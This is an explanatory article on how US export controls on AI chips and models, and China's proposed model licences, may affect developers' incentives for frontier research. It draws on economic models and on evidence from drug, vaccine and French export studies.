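# Export-Style Restrictions and the Incentive to Build More Capable AI

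## What are export-style restrictions on AI, and whose market do they limit?

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before a product, software or technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 restrictions of this kind spread to AI models themselves. The United States barred foreign access to two models of the American developer Anthropic for 18 days in June, and China proposed export licences for its own large models in October. American officials defend their controls on grounds of national security. But keeping a technology from foreign buyers also leaves the company that makes it with fewer customers. That company may then have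 less money, or less reason, for frontier capability work, which is the research, training and testing intended to make the most capable AI models more capable. It may also carry on as before. The effect depends largely on which company a rule restricts and what the rule prohibits it from doing.

### Licences, deemed exports and letters to single companies

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under the steps BIS publishes, a would-be exporter checks whether the regulations cover the item, then where it falls on the Commerce Control List, which gives each class of controlled items a number, and then whether any prohibition applies to the sale. Items without a number of their own often need no licence. A company that needs a licence applies online, and according to the National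 Law Review, the application typically identifies the exporter and gives the item's technical specifications and the quantities. Officials decide under a stated review policy, which matters at least as much as the licence requirement itself. A "presumption of denial" makes the requirement nearly a ban, while a "presumption of approval" means mainly delay and paperwork for the seller. Under case-by-case review, the seller doesn't know what decision to expect.

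The legal definition of an export, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, and lists universities, research institutions and the computer sector among the usual applicants for licences. A rule aimed at foreign customers can therefore also restrict an AI developer's own staff. If the government placed export controls on a model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), the developer would probably need a licence before a researcher on a work visa could handle them in its US office.

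BIS's regulations also let it impose a licence requirement without writing a general rule, by informing a person "individually by specific notice" that certain exports need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, does not publish them, and often follows them with a broader public restriction. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, received one on 26 August 2022. The letter took effect immediately and covered future sales of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 chip to China and Russia, according to the company filing cited in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia said up to $400 million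 of sales were at risk, Fortune (2022) reported. BIS issued the general rule six weeks after the letter.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A developer deciding how much to spend on a model that will go on sale in a year therefore has to consider both the published rules and the chance of a letter that no one outside the government can foresee.

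Whether access to a model over the internet counts as an export is disputed. A customer sends a prompt to the developer's servers and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the servers. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq (2026), point to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which placed remote use of cloud software outside the regulations as long as no technology or source code was transferred. They add that Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The government's likely reply is that access can still transfer the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code,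 the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code, and distillation is similarly laborious. If that reading is right, a restriction on hosted models has a less settled legal basis than a restriction on shipping chips, and a developer might reasonably doubt that it would last.

### Market limits and input limits

A market limit restricts whom a developer may sell to, while an input limit restricts what it may buy or use. One rule often does both, which makes the two easy to confuse. When BIS stops the sale of an advanced chip to a Chinese AI developer, Nvidia loses a customer and the Chinese developer loses a chip. Nvidia might then do less research because sales fund research and give it a reason to do it. The Chinese developer might do less because it can't run the experiments, however many customers it has. Evidence that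 chip controls held back Chinese AI developers would therefore be of very little use in predicting whether an American developer would slow down after losing foreign users.

Restrictions on one company can also help another. Customers who can no longer buy from a restricted supplier may switch to an unrestricted rival, raising its revenue. Chips that cannot go to China may go to American developers instead. BIS plainly had this in mind in January 2026, when it eased the review of some chip sales to China. The licence conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. They also bar production for China from taking up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The limit on the chip maker's market therefore works partly as a guarantee of supply to American AI developers.

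The main measures sort out as follows.

| Measure | Who loses customers | Who loses inputs | Channels to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, 2022 and 2023 | American chip makers | Chinese AI developers | Revenue for the chip makers; inputs for the Chinese developers |
| Model-weight control in the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | American developers of closed models | Their foreign staff and foreign hosts | Revenue, staff, rivals |
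| US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, whose foreign staff it also covered | Revenue, staff, rivals |
| China's proposed model licences, October 2026 | Chinese AI developers | Foreign users of Chinese models | Revenue, rivals |
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Chip makers and data centres outside the United States | Chinese AI developers that rent chips | Revenue for the sellers; inputs for the Chinese developers |

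### The American rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the first rule in the present series, which controlled advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later. The 2022 rule used a capability threshold, a level of performance above which a restriction applies, and one of its tests was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the slowed chips to China as the A800 and H800.

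The October 2023 rule closed that route. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the data-exchange test, kept the performance threshold and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not assemble restricted computing power from many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to about forty countries and based it on a buyer's headquarters as well as its location, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary now counted as Chinese. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia responded with another reduced-performance chip, the H20.

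BIS then required a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025, but in August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued on 15 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, first brought AI models under the export regulations. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners of the United States needed no licence for advanced chips, most other countries received limited allocations of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight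 models, whose developers do not publish the parameters. This would have been a general market limit on American AI developers. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No developer ever worked under a standing control on model weights, so nobody can measure how one affects research.

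After the retreat, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department said about a year after the May 2025 announcement that it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad, but it did not ask data centres to stop using chips they already had.

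The interim final rule of November 2026 deals with renting directly. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance. To find it one takes twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, counted in trillions per second) and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved; the aggregate is the sum over all the chips in a group. An Nvidia H100 comes to 15,832, so the threshold works out as

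12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The *National Law Review* calculates that five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 equipment exceed the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. It also notes that, in the preamble, BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company when a data centre's customer, of any nationality, uses it to train models for that company or to supply models to it. A rule on inputs could therefore also limit the market of a developer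 that runs its models in a large foreign data centre and sells them to Chinese firms. The text does not cover data centres inside the United States.

BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule. The rule may still change. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. On 1 December both Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) described the rule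 without mentioning any amendment.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, so American regulations contain no standing control written for AI models or their weights. BIS could write one. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest it could use a holding category on the control list for models above stated technical parameters. Until BIS writes such a control, any limit on an American AI developer's market will most likely come by letter.

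### Four meanings of "slow"

When a company loses customers, its revenue falls, but its research does not necessarily slow. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 inventory and purchase commitments after the new licence requirement, yet its total revenue was 69 percent higher than a year earlier. These figures show the size of the loss but not whether Nvidia's research slowed. A claim that a restriction slowed an AI developer has to mean something more definite than lost sales.

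A weaker incentive to build more capable AI could mean that a developer spends less on research. Outsiders can track research spending at a publicly traded company because it reports the figure every quarter. A private AI developer need not publish such accounts, and even a published total would combine frontier capability work with product engineering and other work.

Or the developer could train its next model with less computing power, or start training later than planned. This meaning is the most closely tied to the pace of AI progress and the hardest to check. Outsiders can estimate a developer's capacity from its chip purchases and its data centres' electricity supply, but they usually can't see how it divides that capacity between training new models and serving customers. They learn that a training run was postponed only if the company announces it or an employee talks.

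Release dates are public, but they can mislead people about the pace of AI research. A developer barred from selling a model abroad can delay its release but still finish the model and use it internally, including for AI research, which requires no outside customers. Someone who looked only at release dates would wrongly conclude that the company's research had slowed.

Finally, a developer may put the same effort into different products. Nvidia designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 because American export thresholds made those designs worth selling. An AI developer facing a capability threshold might likewise build models that stay just below it, or turn to products for domestic customers. This change would show in the specifications of the company's products but hardly at all in its spending, which could stay level while work on frontier capabilities shrank.

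All four meanings also require comparing what the developer did with what it would have done without the restriction. A company that doubles its research budget after losing a market has still slowed if it would otherwise have tripled that budget. Because the industry is growing so fast, comparing one company before and after a restriction provides little evidence. It is better to compare it with similar companies that kept their customers, where they can be found.

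## Does a smaller market lead a company to do less research?

A company spends about as much to develop a drug or train an AI model whether a thousand people use the result or a hundred million do, but it earns more when it has more customers. It can therefore justify a larger research budget when it expects more sales, and only a smaller one if it loses part of its addressable market (all the customers it could lawfully and practically sell to). Economists call the change in research that follows from a change in expected sales the market-size effect. They largely agree that it exists, but their estimates of its size differ widely. The simplest case is a company with no rivals, since a rival's reaction can strengthen the effect or reverse it.

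### A formula for the research budget

Suppose that a company spends R on research and gets aR^b units of results, such as improvements in a model's performance. The number a measures how productive its researchers are. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly returns diminish. If b is 1/2, for example, the company has to spend four times as much to get twice the results. Let M be the size of the market, and let pM be what the company earns from each unit of results, after the cost of serving its customers. Its profit is then

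profit = apMR^b − R.

The company gains from more research as long as another dollar of it brings in more than a dollar. It should stop where the last dollar brings in exactly one, which is where bapMR^(b−1) = 1. Solving for R gives the best budget:

R* = (bapM)^(1/(1−b)).

The exponent is greater than one, so research spending falls by a larger percentage than the market does. This is because the best research budget is a fixed share b of earnings, and earnings fall for two reasons when the market shrinks. The company has fewer customers, and because it does less research, it also has a less valuable product to sell them.

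Suppose a company loses 30 percent of its market. (The numbers in this and all later worked examples are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.) If b is 1/2, spending varies with the square of the market, so it falls by 51 percent (0.7² = 0.49), while results fall by 30 percent. If b is 1/3, spending falls by about 41 percent but results fall by only about 16 percent, because the last dollars in the old budget added very little. A research budget can therefore shrink much more than progress does, and an outsider who sees only the budget will tend to overestimate the damage.

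In the formula, all the value of research comes from sales. But an AI developer also benefits from using its model internally. If half the value of a better model comes from sources other than sales, losing 30 percent of the market reduces the total value of each unit of results by only 15 percent. With b at 1/2, research spending then falls by about 28 percent (0.85² ≈ 0.72) instead of 51 percent.

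Market growth can hide the loss completely. A market that doubles every year makes up a 30 percent cut in about six months (solving 0.7 × 2^t = 1 for t in years), while one growing by 20 percent a year needs almost two years. But the company is still 30 percent below where it would have been without the restriction. In the doubling market, its research budget follows the path it would have taken anyway, about six months late. This is the mildest case, because it assumes the restriction doesn't affect market growth. If the market grows partly because the company's own models improve, less research slows that growth and the gap widens. If growth slowed from a doubling each year to a factor of 1.8, the company would be 43 percent below its unrestricted level after two years.

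### The evidence from drugs and vaccines

Economists have had difficulty measuring how market size affects research because a large market attracts research, and successful research also enlarges the market by producing better products. To separate the two effects, they need a change in market size that research did not cause.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the American baby boom to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. People of different ages buy different drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs used mostly by the young shrank and the market for drugs used by the middle-aged grew, for reasons that had nothing to do with pharmaceutical science. Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to work out how much each age group spent on each category. They held these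 spending patterns fixed and let only the population and incomes of the age groups change between 1970 and 2000. They then compared the resulting "potential market" for each category with the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with 3.8 percent more new drugs, excluding generics, and 3.5 percent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, a stricter measure of innovation. These percentages are large because actual drug use grew faster than the potential market. Between 1980 and 2000, it grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in the potential market. A 1 percent larger actual market therefore went with roughly 1 percent more new drugs, which economists call an elasticity of about one.

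The estimate is weaker in some versions. When Acemoglu and Linn gave every category equal weight, the response of nongeneric drugs to a 1 percent larger potential market fell to 1.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. More importantly here, they compared categories within the same five-year period, which shows where drug companies directed their research but not how much they did in total. When they removed the controls for period, the response fell to 0.22 percent for nongeneric drugs and 0.41 percent for new active ingredients. They note that other changes over the thirty years explain at least part of the difference. Still, the lower figures suggest that an industry that loses one market may mostly turn to another.

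A later estimate is considerably smaller. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, put the elasticity at 0.23, which means that a 10 percent larger market leads to about 2.3 percent more new drugs. They used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, projected what each drug would earn over its lifetime, and counted only new chemical entities that companies had launched. To isolate demand that research had not created, they used population, national income and deaths from the diseases that each class of drugs treats. Their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the specification.

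At an elasticity of 0.23, it takes about $2.5 billion in additional lifetime revenue to produce one more drug. Dubois and colleagues check this against the industry's accounts. Developing a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion, and making and selling it uses up about half of its revenue, so a company needs $1.6 to $2 billion in sales to break even. The $2.5 billion estimate is somewhat above that range.

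Dubois and colleagues suggest that research grows so much more slowly than the market because a larger market attracts more companies, which compete on price and reduce what each new drug can earn, because some of these companies duplicate one another's work, and because the easier discoveries run out. Their objection to Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4, that it would require each additional drug to cost less to discover than the one before, mistakes a response to the potential market for a response to revenue. After conversion to actual use, Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity is roughly one, compared with roughly a quarter for Dubois and colleagues. Differences in what the two teams counted can't explain much of this gap, because Acemoglu and Linn found nearly the same response for new active ingredients as for nongeneric drugs in general. Higher profit margins in the United States may explain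 some of it, as Dubois and colleagues note.

The vaccine industry offers a closer parallel to a sudden government decision. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. None of these policies was a response to a new vaccine. Finkelstein compared the six diseases they affected with up to 26 others. Before the policies, each affected disease had about 0.5 clinical trials a year, and the policies led to about 1.2 more. The increase began after about a year, and the number of trials stayed at the higher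 level.

The response was more modest in money terms. For each additional dollar of yearly revenue they expected from a vaccine, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research for it. Finkelstein found no effect on earlier stages of research that she could distinguish from chance, in either animal tests or patent filings. An earlier version of the work, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, described clinical trials as the commercialisation of existing technology and the earlier stages as attempts to develop something fundamentally new. If AI developers behaved in the same way, a smaller market would reduce spending on finished products before it reduced spending on more basic research. The evidence for this is limited, however, because her estimate for animal tests was compatible with anything from a moderate decrease to a near doubling, and she considered the underlying data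 much weaker than the data on clinical trials.

### French exporters

Drug research is an unusual business, and none of these policies concerned foreign trade. In *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024) tested how export demand affected manufacturing companies in France. They recorded which products each company sold to which countries in an initial year, usually 1994, and then tracked how much of those products the same countries bought from every country except France. For example, if Brazil began to import more pumps from other countries, a French pump maker that already sold to Brazil probably faced higher demand too, and its own inventions were very unlikely to have caused the increase.

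When export demand grew, the French companies' sales and employment rose at once, and their patents rose after two to five years. Across French manufacturing, a 1 percent change in export demand changed the number of new inventions that companies patented by 62, an elasticity of 0.81.

All of this response came from companies that started with above-median productivity. Aghion and colleagues found that the less productive companies also received the additional demand, as their sales and employment grew just as much. They propose that a growing export market attracts new sellers, who take customers mainly from weaker companies. A larger market gives every company more reason to innovate, but for weak companies the new competition offsets much or all of this, and it can leave the least productive with less reason to innovate than before.

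The leading AI developers presumably resemble the more productive French companies, so this is evidence that they would respond to a loss of foreign demand. But a fall in foreign demand hurts all sellers, whereas an export control bars one seller from demand that others can still serve. Aghion and colleagues also studied markets that grew or shrank while companies were already active in them, not markets that closed completely. They couldn't test whether sales at home have the same effect as sales abroad.

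The estimates imply the following results for a market that shrinks by 30 percent, assuming the elasticities hold for a change that large.

| Study | What counts as a result | Elasticity | Results lost when the market falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn, relative to actual drug use | New drugs approved | About 1 | About 30% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, without controls for period, relative to the potential market | New drugs approved | 0.22 to 0.41 | 8% to 14% |
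| Dubois and colleagues | New chemical entities launched | 0.23 | About 8% |
| Aghion and colleagues | New inventions patented | 0.81 | About 25% |

The range of these estimates should not be taken as a forecast for AI. Apart from the estimates without controls for period, all of these studies compare one class of drugs, one disease or one company with others. Such comparisons are a better guide to the effects of an order against a single developer than to those of a rule covering the whole industry, because researchers and money that leave one company can go to another. The studies also concern products that are of no use to their makers until somebody buys them. An AI developer can use its own models, which gives it a reason to continue its research that a drug company doesn't have, so a smaller market should reduce its research less.

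AI also differs from drugs in the cost of serving customers. A pill is cheap to make once a company has developed the drug, whereas every answer from a hosted AI model uses computing power. A developer short of chips has to divide them between customers and research. If it loses foreign customers, it loses revenue but can use the chips that served them for research, so it might train models faster for a while. It can keep doing this only as long as it can pay for the chips without those customers.

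The timing of this effect is harder to judge. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that drug companies respond to market changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead, because a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. AI developers release new models far more often, so they can adjust their plans sooner. But a restriction that lasts for weeks is unlikely to affect research by shrinking the market, unless it changes what the developer expects to sell in later years.

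### The incentive channel and the cash channel

Losing sales can lead a company to do less research because the next product no longer seems worth building (the incentive channel) or because the company can no longer pay to develop it (the cash channel). A restriction can affect one channel without much affecting the other.

Dubois and colleagues explain when current revenue affects research separately from expected profit. If a company could always raise money on fair terms, it would choose projects only by their expected profit. In practice, outside money often costs more than a company's own. When it does, a fall in current revenue reduces research even if the prospects for the next product have not changed.

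Economists have found it hard to tell whether companies do more research because they have more cash or because they expect to earn more from new products. Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate by Giacotto and others that a 1 percent rise in drug prices leads to 0.58 percent more research spending, but higher prices both give companies more cash and raise expected earnings from future drugs. The same problem affects a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood of Medicare's decision to cover prescription drugs, which found 2.8 percent more early-stage trials for each 1 percent of market growth. Finkelstein's vaccine results probably reflect incentives, since she describes the pharmaceutical industry as rich in capital and unlikely to lack money for trials. Aghion and colleagues take the delay between sales and patents as confirmation of a market-size effect. However, the delay does not rule out the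 cash explanation, because a company that puts extra revenue straight into research also has to wait for inventions.

The channels matter for AI because restrictions differ in length and in how much notice they give. Suppose a developer has $3 billion a year in foreign sales. An 18-day ban costs it about $150 million in sales. This leaves the developer with less cash but barely affects whether a model due next year is worth training, provided that customers return and the developer doesn't expect another ban. Suppose instead that the government announces a permanent ban to begin in two years. The developer loses no revenue today, but it may already cancel a model that would have gone on sale after the ban began.

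When investors fund a developer's research because they expect future sales, a restriction that makes those sales doubtful can reduce the developer's cash before it loses any customers. But investors may cover the lost revenue if they believe the developer will earn enough at home, or if they care mainly about how capable its models become. The research budget would then depend little on current revenue.

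### When the restriction starts at a threshold

Some restrictions, such as the American chip rules, apply only above a capability threshold. A developer can then keep all its foreign customers by staying below the threshold, and it loses them only for models that exceed it. Such a rule directly affects frontier capability work because it lowers the return on improving the best model.

The formula above also assumes that a company can cut its budget gradually, but a large training run may be closer to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the next step in capability costs $9 billion and would take a developer's model over the threshold. It would add $6 billion in value from customers at home, $4 billion from customers abroad and $2 billion from the developer's own use. These gains are on top of the earnings from the existing model, which the developer may keep selling abroad.

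| Case ($ billion, illustrative) | Home | Abroad | Own use | Cost | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 4 | 2 | 9 | +3 |
| No foreign sales above the threshold | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| The same, but own use is worth more | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| The same, but a weaker version recovers half the foreign value | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +1 |

The step is profitable only with foreign sales, so under the restriction the developer doesn't take it. If the step had been worth $8 billion at home, the developer would have gone ahead, and the restriction would have reduced its profit without slowing its research. The effect depends on how close a step is to breaking even, so the same rule may stop one project completely and leave another untouched. Across many developers and projects the response would look smoother, because the rule would stop only the steps that depended on foreign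 customers.

A developer's own use of the stronger model can reverse the decision. If the model speeds up the developer's research enough to be worth $4 billion instead of $2 billion, building it becomes profitable again even without foreign customers. The developer then has good reason to build the model even if it delays or limits the release.

A weaker version for export also makes the step worthwhile, as long as it costs less than $1 billion to prepare. The restriction then changes what foreign customers receive but not the pace of research. A developer could instead give up the step and design for the threshold, as Nvidia did with its slowed chips. Suppose the developer could spend $3 billion making its existing model cheaper to run and earn $5 billion from customers at home and abroad as a result. Its researchers would then work on lowering costs rather than increasing capability.

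The effect on research depends largely on what the threshold measures. If it measures a model's performance, a developer can keep its foreign sales only by holding performance down. If it measures the computing power used in training, the developer has a new reason to look for ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Those methods could well improve its strongest models too, so the threshold might redirect frontier capability work without reducing it.

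### When nobody knows whether a licence will come

Under case-by-case review, a developer may have to commit billions before it learns whether it can sell abroad. The main point of the economics of investment under uncertainty is that waiting has value when a company can't recover its money and will know more later. A project that would be profitable on average may therefore not be worth starting today.

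Take the same step, with its cost of $9 billion, and let q be the chance of a licence for the full model. If the developer starts at once, it can count on $8 billion from home and own use, plus $4 billion with probability q. Its expected gain in billions is

8 + 4q − 9 = 4q − 1,

which is positive if q is above 25 percent. But suppose that it can wait for the decision first. If officials approve, it builds the model and gains 3. If they refuse, it builds nothing and avoids a loss of 1. Let the delay cost a tenth of the gain, because the model arrives later. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 3q = 2.7q. Starting at once is the better choice only if 4q − 1 exceeds 2.7q, which requires a q of more than 77 percent. At even odds, the developer expects to gain $1 billion by starting now and $1.35 billion by waiting, so it waits.

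The project is still profitable, but uncertainty has raised, from 25 percent to 77 percent, the odds that the developer needs before it will start. This will probably delay the training run rather than cancel it. A presumption of approval, with q close to 100 percent, would let the developer start. A presumption of denial, with q close to zero, would lead it to drop the step unless its own use or the home market could cover the cost. Delay is mainly a problem under case-by-case review, where q lies between these extremes.

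Two features of AI weaken this argument. First, the field moves quickly, so a developer loses a lot by waiting. If a delay loses half the gain instead of a tenth, the developer should start as soon as q passes 40 percent, and pressure from a rival could lower that figure further. Second, the developer can recover part of its outlay by using the same chips to serve customers or train a different model. However, the wait may be longer than in the example, since a developer may not know the specifications required for a licence application until it has trained the model.

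A sudden letter of the kind that BIS sent to Anthropic can arrive at any time, including after the model has gone on sale, so the developer learns little by waiting. The risk simply lowers the expected value of foreign sales. If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a letter will wipe out the foreign value of its new model, it should count $3.2 billion from abroad instead of $4 billion, and the step is still comfortably profitable. It would have reason to stop only if it put the chance above 75 percent. On these numbers, an unpredictable letter slows research less than a licence decision known to be pending, though companies may well find the letter more alarming.

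A restriction can also have less effect on research when companies are unsure how long it will last. Finkelstein observed that when research takes a long time and future policy is uncertain, companies may be wise not to base their investments on current policy. She was discussing policies that enlarge a market, but the reasoning applies equally to policies that shrink one. A developer that expects the government to lift a ban soon has little reason to cancel a model that will take a year to build. An American company that cut its research when the Diffusion Rule appeared would have been responding to a control on model weights that never took effect.

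## How does competition with a rival change the answer?

A company that postpones its research loses time, and if it has a rival, it may also lose customers, because the rival may finish the better product first. Competition can therefore keep a developer's research going after an export control has reduced its sales. It can also make the control more damaging, for instance when the lost customers go to the rival. The effect of competition depends largely on who loses the market and on what a company loses by coming second.

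### A race for one prize

The simplest models describe a patent race, in which the first company to succeed takes the whole prize and the others get nothing. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, supposed that several identical companies each pay for their research at the start. Let x be what a company spends, h(x) its resulting rate of success per year, a the combined rate of its rivals, r the rate at which it discounts the future and V the prize. Its expected profit is

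Vh(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x.

Adding a competitor makes each company less likely to win the race, so each spends less. Total spending across the industry still rises, and the invention arrives sooner.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the timing of the costs. In their version a company pays a fixed sum F to enter and then x per year until somebody wins:

(Vh(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F.

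In Lee and Wilde's version, where companies pay as they go, more rivals mean a shorter race, so a company that raises its yearly spending has to keep it up for less time. This saving outweighs the lower chance of winning, and each company spends more. If the rate of success rises with the square root of spending and the companies barely discount the future, a third competitor leads each of the first two to spend 44 percent more. In Loury's version, where companies commit their spending up front, each spends 11 percent less under the same assumptions. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay researchers as they go.

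In both models, companies spend less on research when the prize is smaller. If the prize, V, falls by 30 percent for every competitor, each company's spending falls by 30 percent in Loury's version of the example and by 51 percent in Lee and Wilde's. Rivalry alone therefore does not keep research spending from falling when all competitors share the loss. But both models assume that the companies are identical and that none has an existing product to protect.

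### The company that already has customers

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company with profits to protect gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. For example, a company that earns 60 from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one gains only 40 by developing it, because the better product would replace the current one. A newcomer that could take the whole market would gain the full 100. Economists call this the replacement effect.

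Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the established company can't count on keeping its 60. If the newcomer gets the better product first, the two will compete, and the established company might earn 20 and the newcomer 50. The established company therefore earns 80 more by being first, since it would get 100 instead of 20. The newcomer gains only 50, so the established company will pay more to be first. This holds whenever one company alone earns more than two competitors earn together, which is usually the case because competitors push prices down.

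The two arguments differ mainly over whether success is certain. Gilbert and Newbery treated the invention like an item at an auction, which goes to the highest bidder. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect returns when success is uncertain and the new product would take over the whole market. The established company keeps earning its 60 until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. For the leading AI developers the replacement effect is probably weak, because a close rival is likely to make their current models obsolete soon anyway.

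How much an export control reduces the stake in this example depends on what it covers. If it removes 30 percent of everything the established company could sell, the 100 becomes 70 and the 20 becomes 14, so the stake falls by 30 percent, from 80 to 56. If the control covers only the better product, the company can sell that at home for 70 and keep selling the old one abroad for 18. Its stake is then 88 − 20 = 68, which is 15 percent below the original 80.

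### Close rivals and distant ones

Philippe Aghion and four colleagues tried to reconcile these opposing forces in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In industries where the leading companies are level with each other, tougher competition cuts the profits of those that stay level, so each has more reason to pull ahead. But when one company trails another, tougher competition reduces what the trailing company would earn by catching up, so it does less research.

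The mix of industries changes as competition grows. Where competition is weak, level companies earn good profits and have little reason to try to get ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition raises innovation. Where competition is intense, one company soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a laggard and more competition lowers innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. Aghion and his colleagues found this shape among British listed companies between 1973 and 1994, using profit margins to measure competition and patents weighted by citations from later patents to measure innovation.

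Later work has not confirmed the curve as a general rule. Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the same data and found that competition and innovation rose together until 1982 and had no relationship afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, and suggested that British industries had more companies with similar levels of technology.

The curve is of limited use for export controls because it describes how hard companies compete, while a control also changes how much there is to compete for. The mechanism behind the curve is more helpful. A restriction on the leader may help a trailing company catch up and give both more reason to push ahead, while a restriction on the trailing company may discourage it further.

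### A contest between two developers

AI developers don't race for a single patent, and the company that comes second can still sell its model. A contest in which each side wins in proportion to its effort fits them better. If company 1 spends x1 and company 2 spends x2, company 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2), or takes that share of the market. Its expected profit is

V1 × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1.

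As before, company 1 does best where its last dollar brings in exactly one, so V1x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1. The condition for company 2 is V2x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other shows that the two efforts stand in the same ratio as the two prizes. Substituting this back gives

x1 = V1²V2/(V1 + V2)² and x2 = V2²V1/(V1 + V2)².

The last column of the table adds a cost of 100 for the company that loses.

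| Case | Prizes | Efforts | Efforts if defeat also costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 and 100 | 25.0 and 25.0 | 50.0 and 50.0 |
| One company loses 30 | 70 and 100 | 17.0 and 24.2 | 42.2 and 49.7 |
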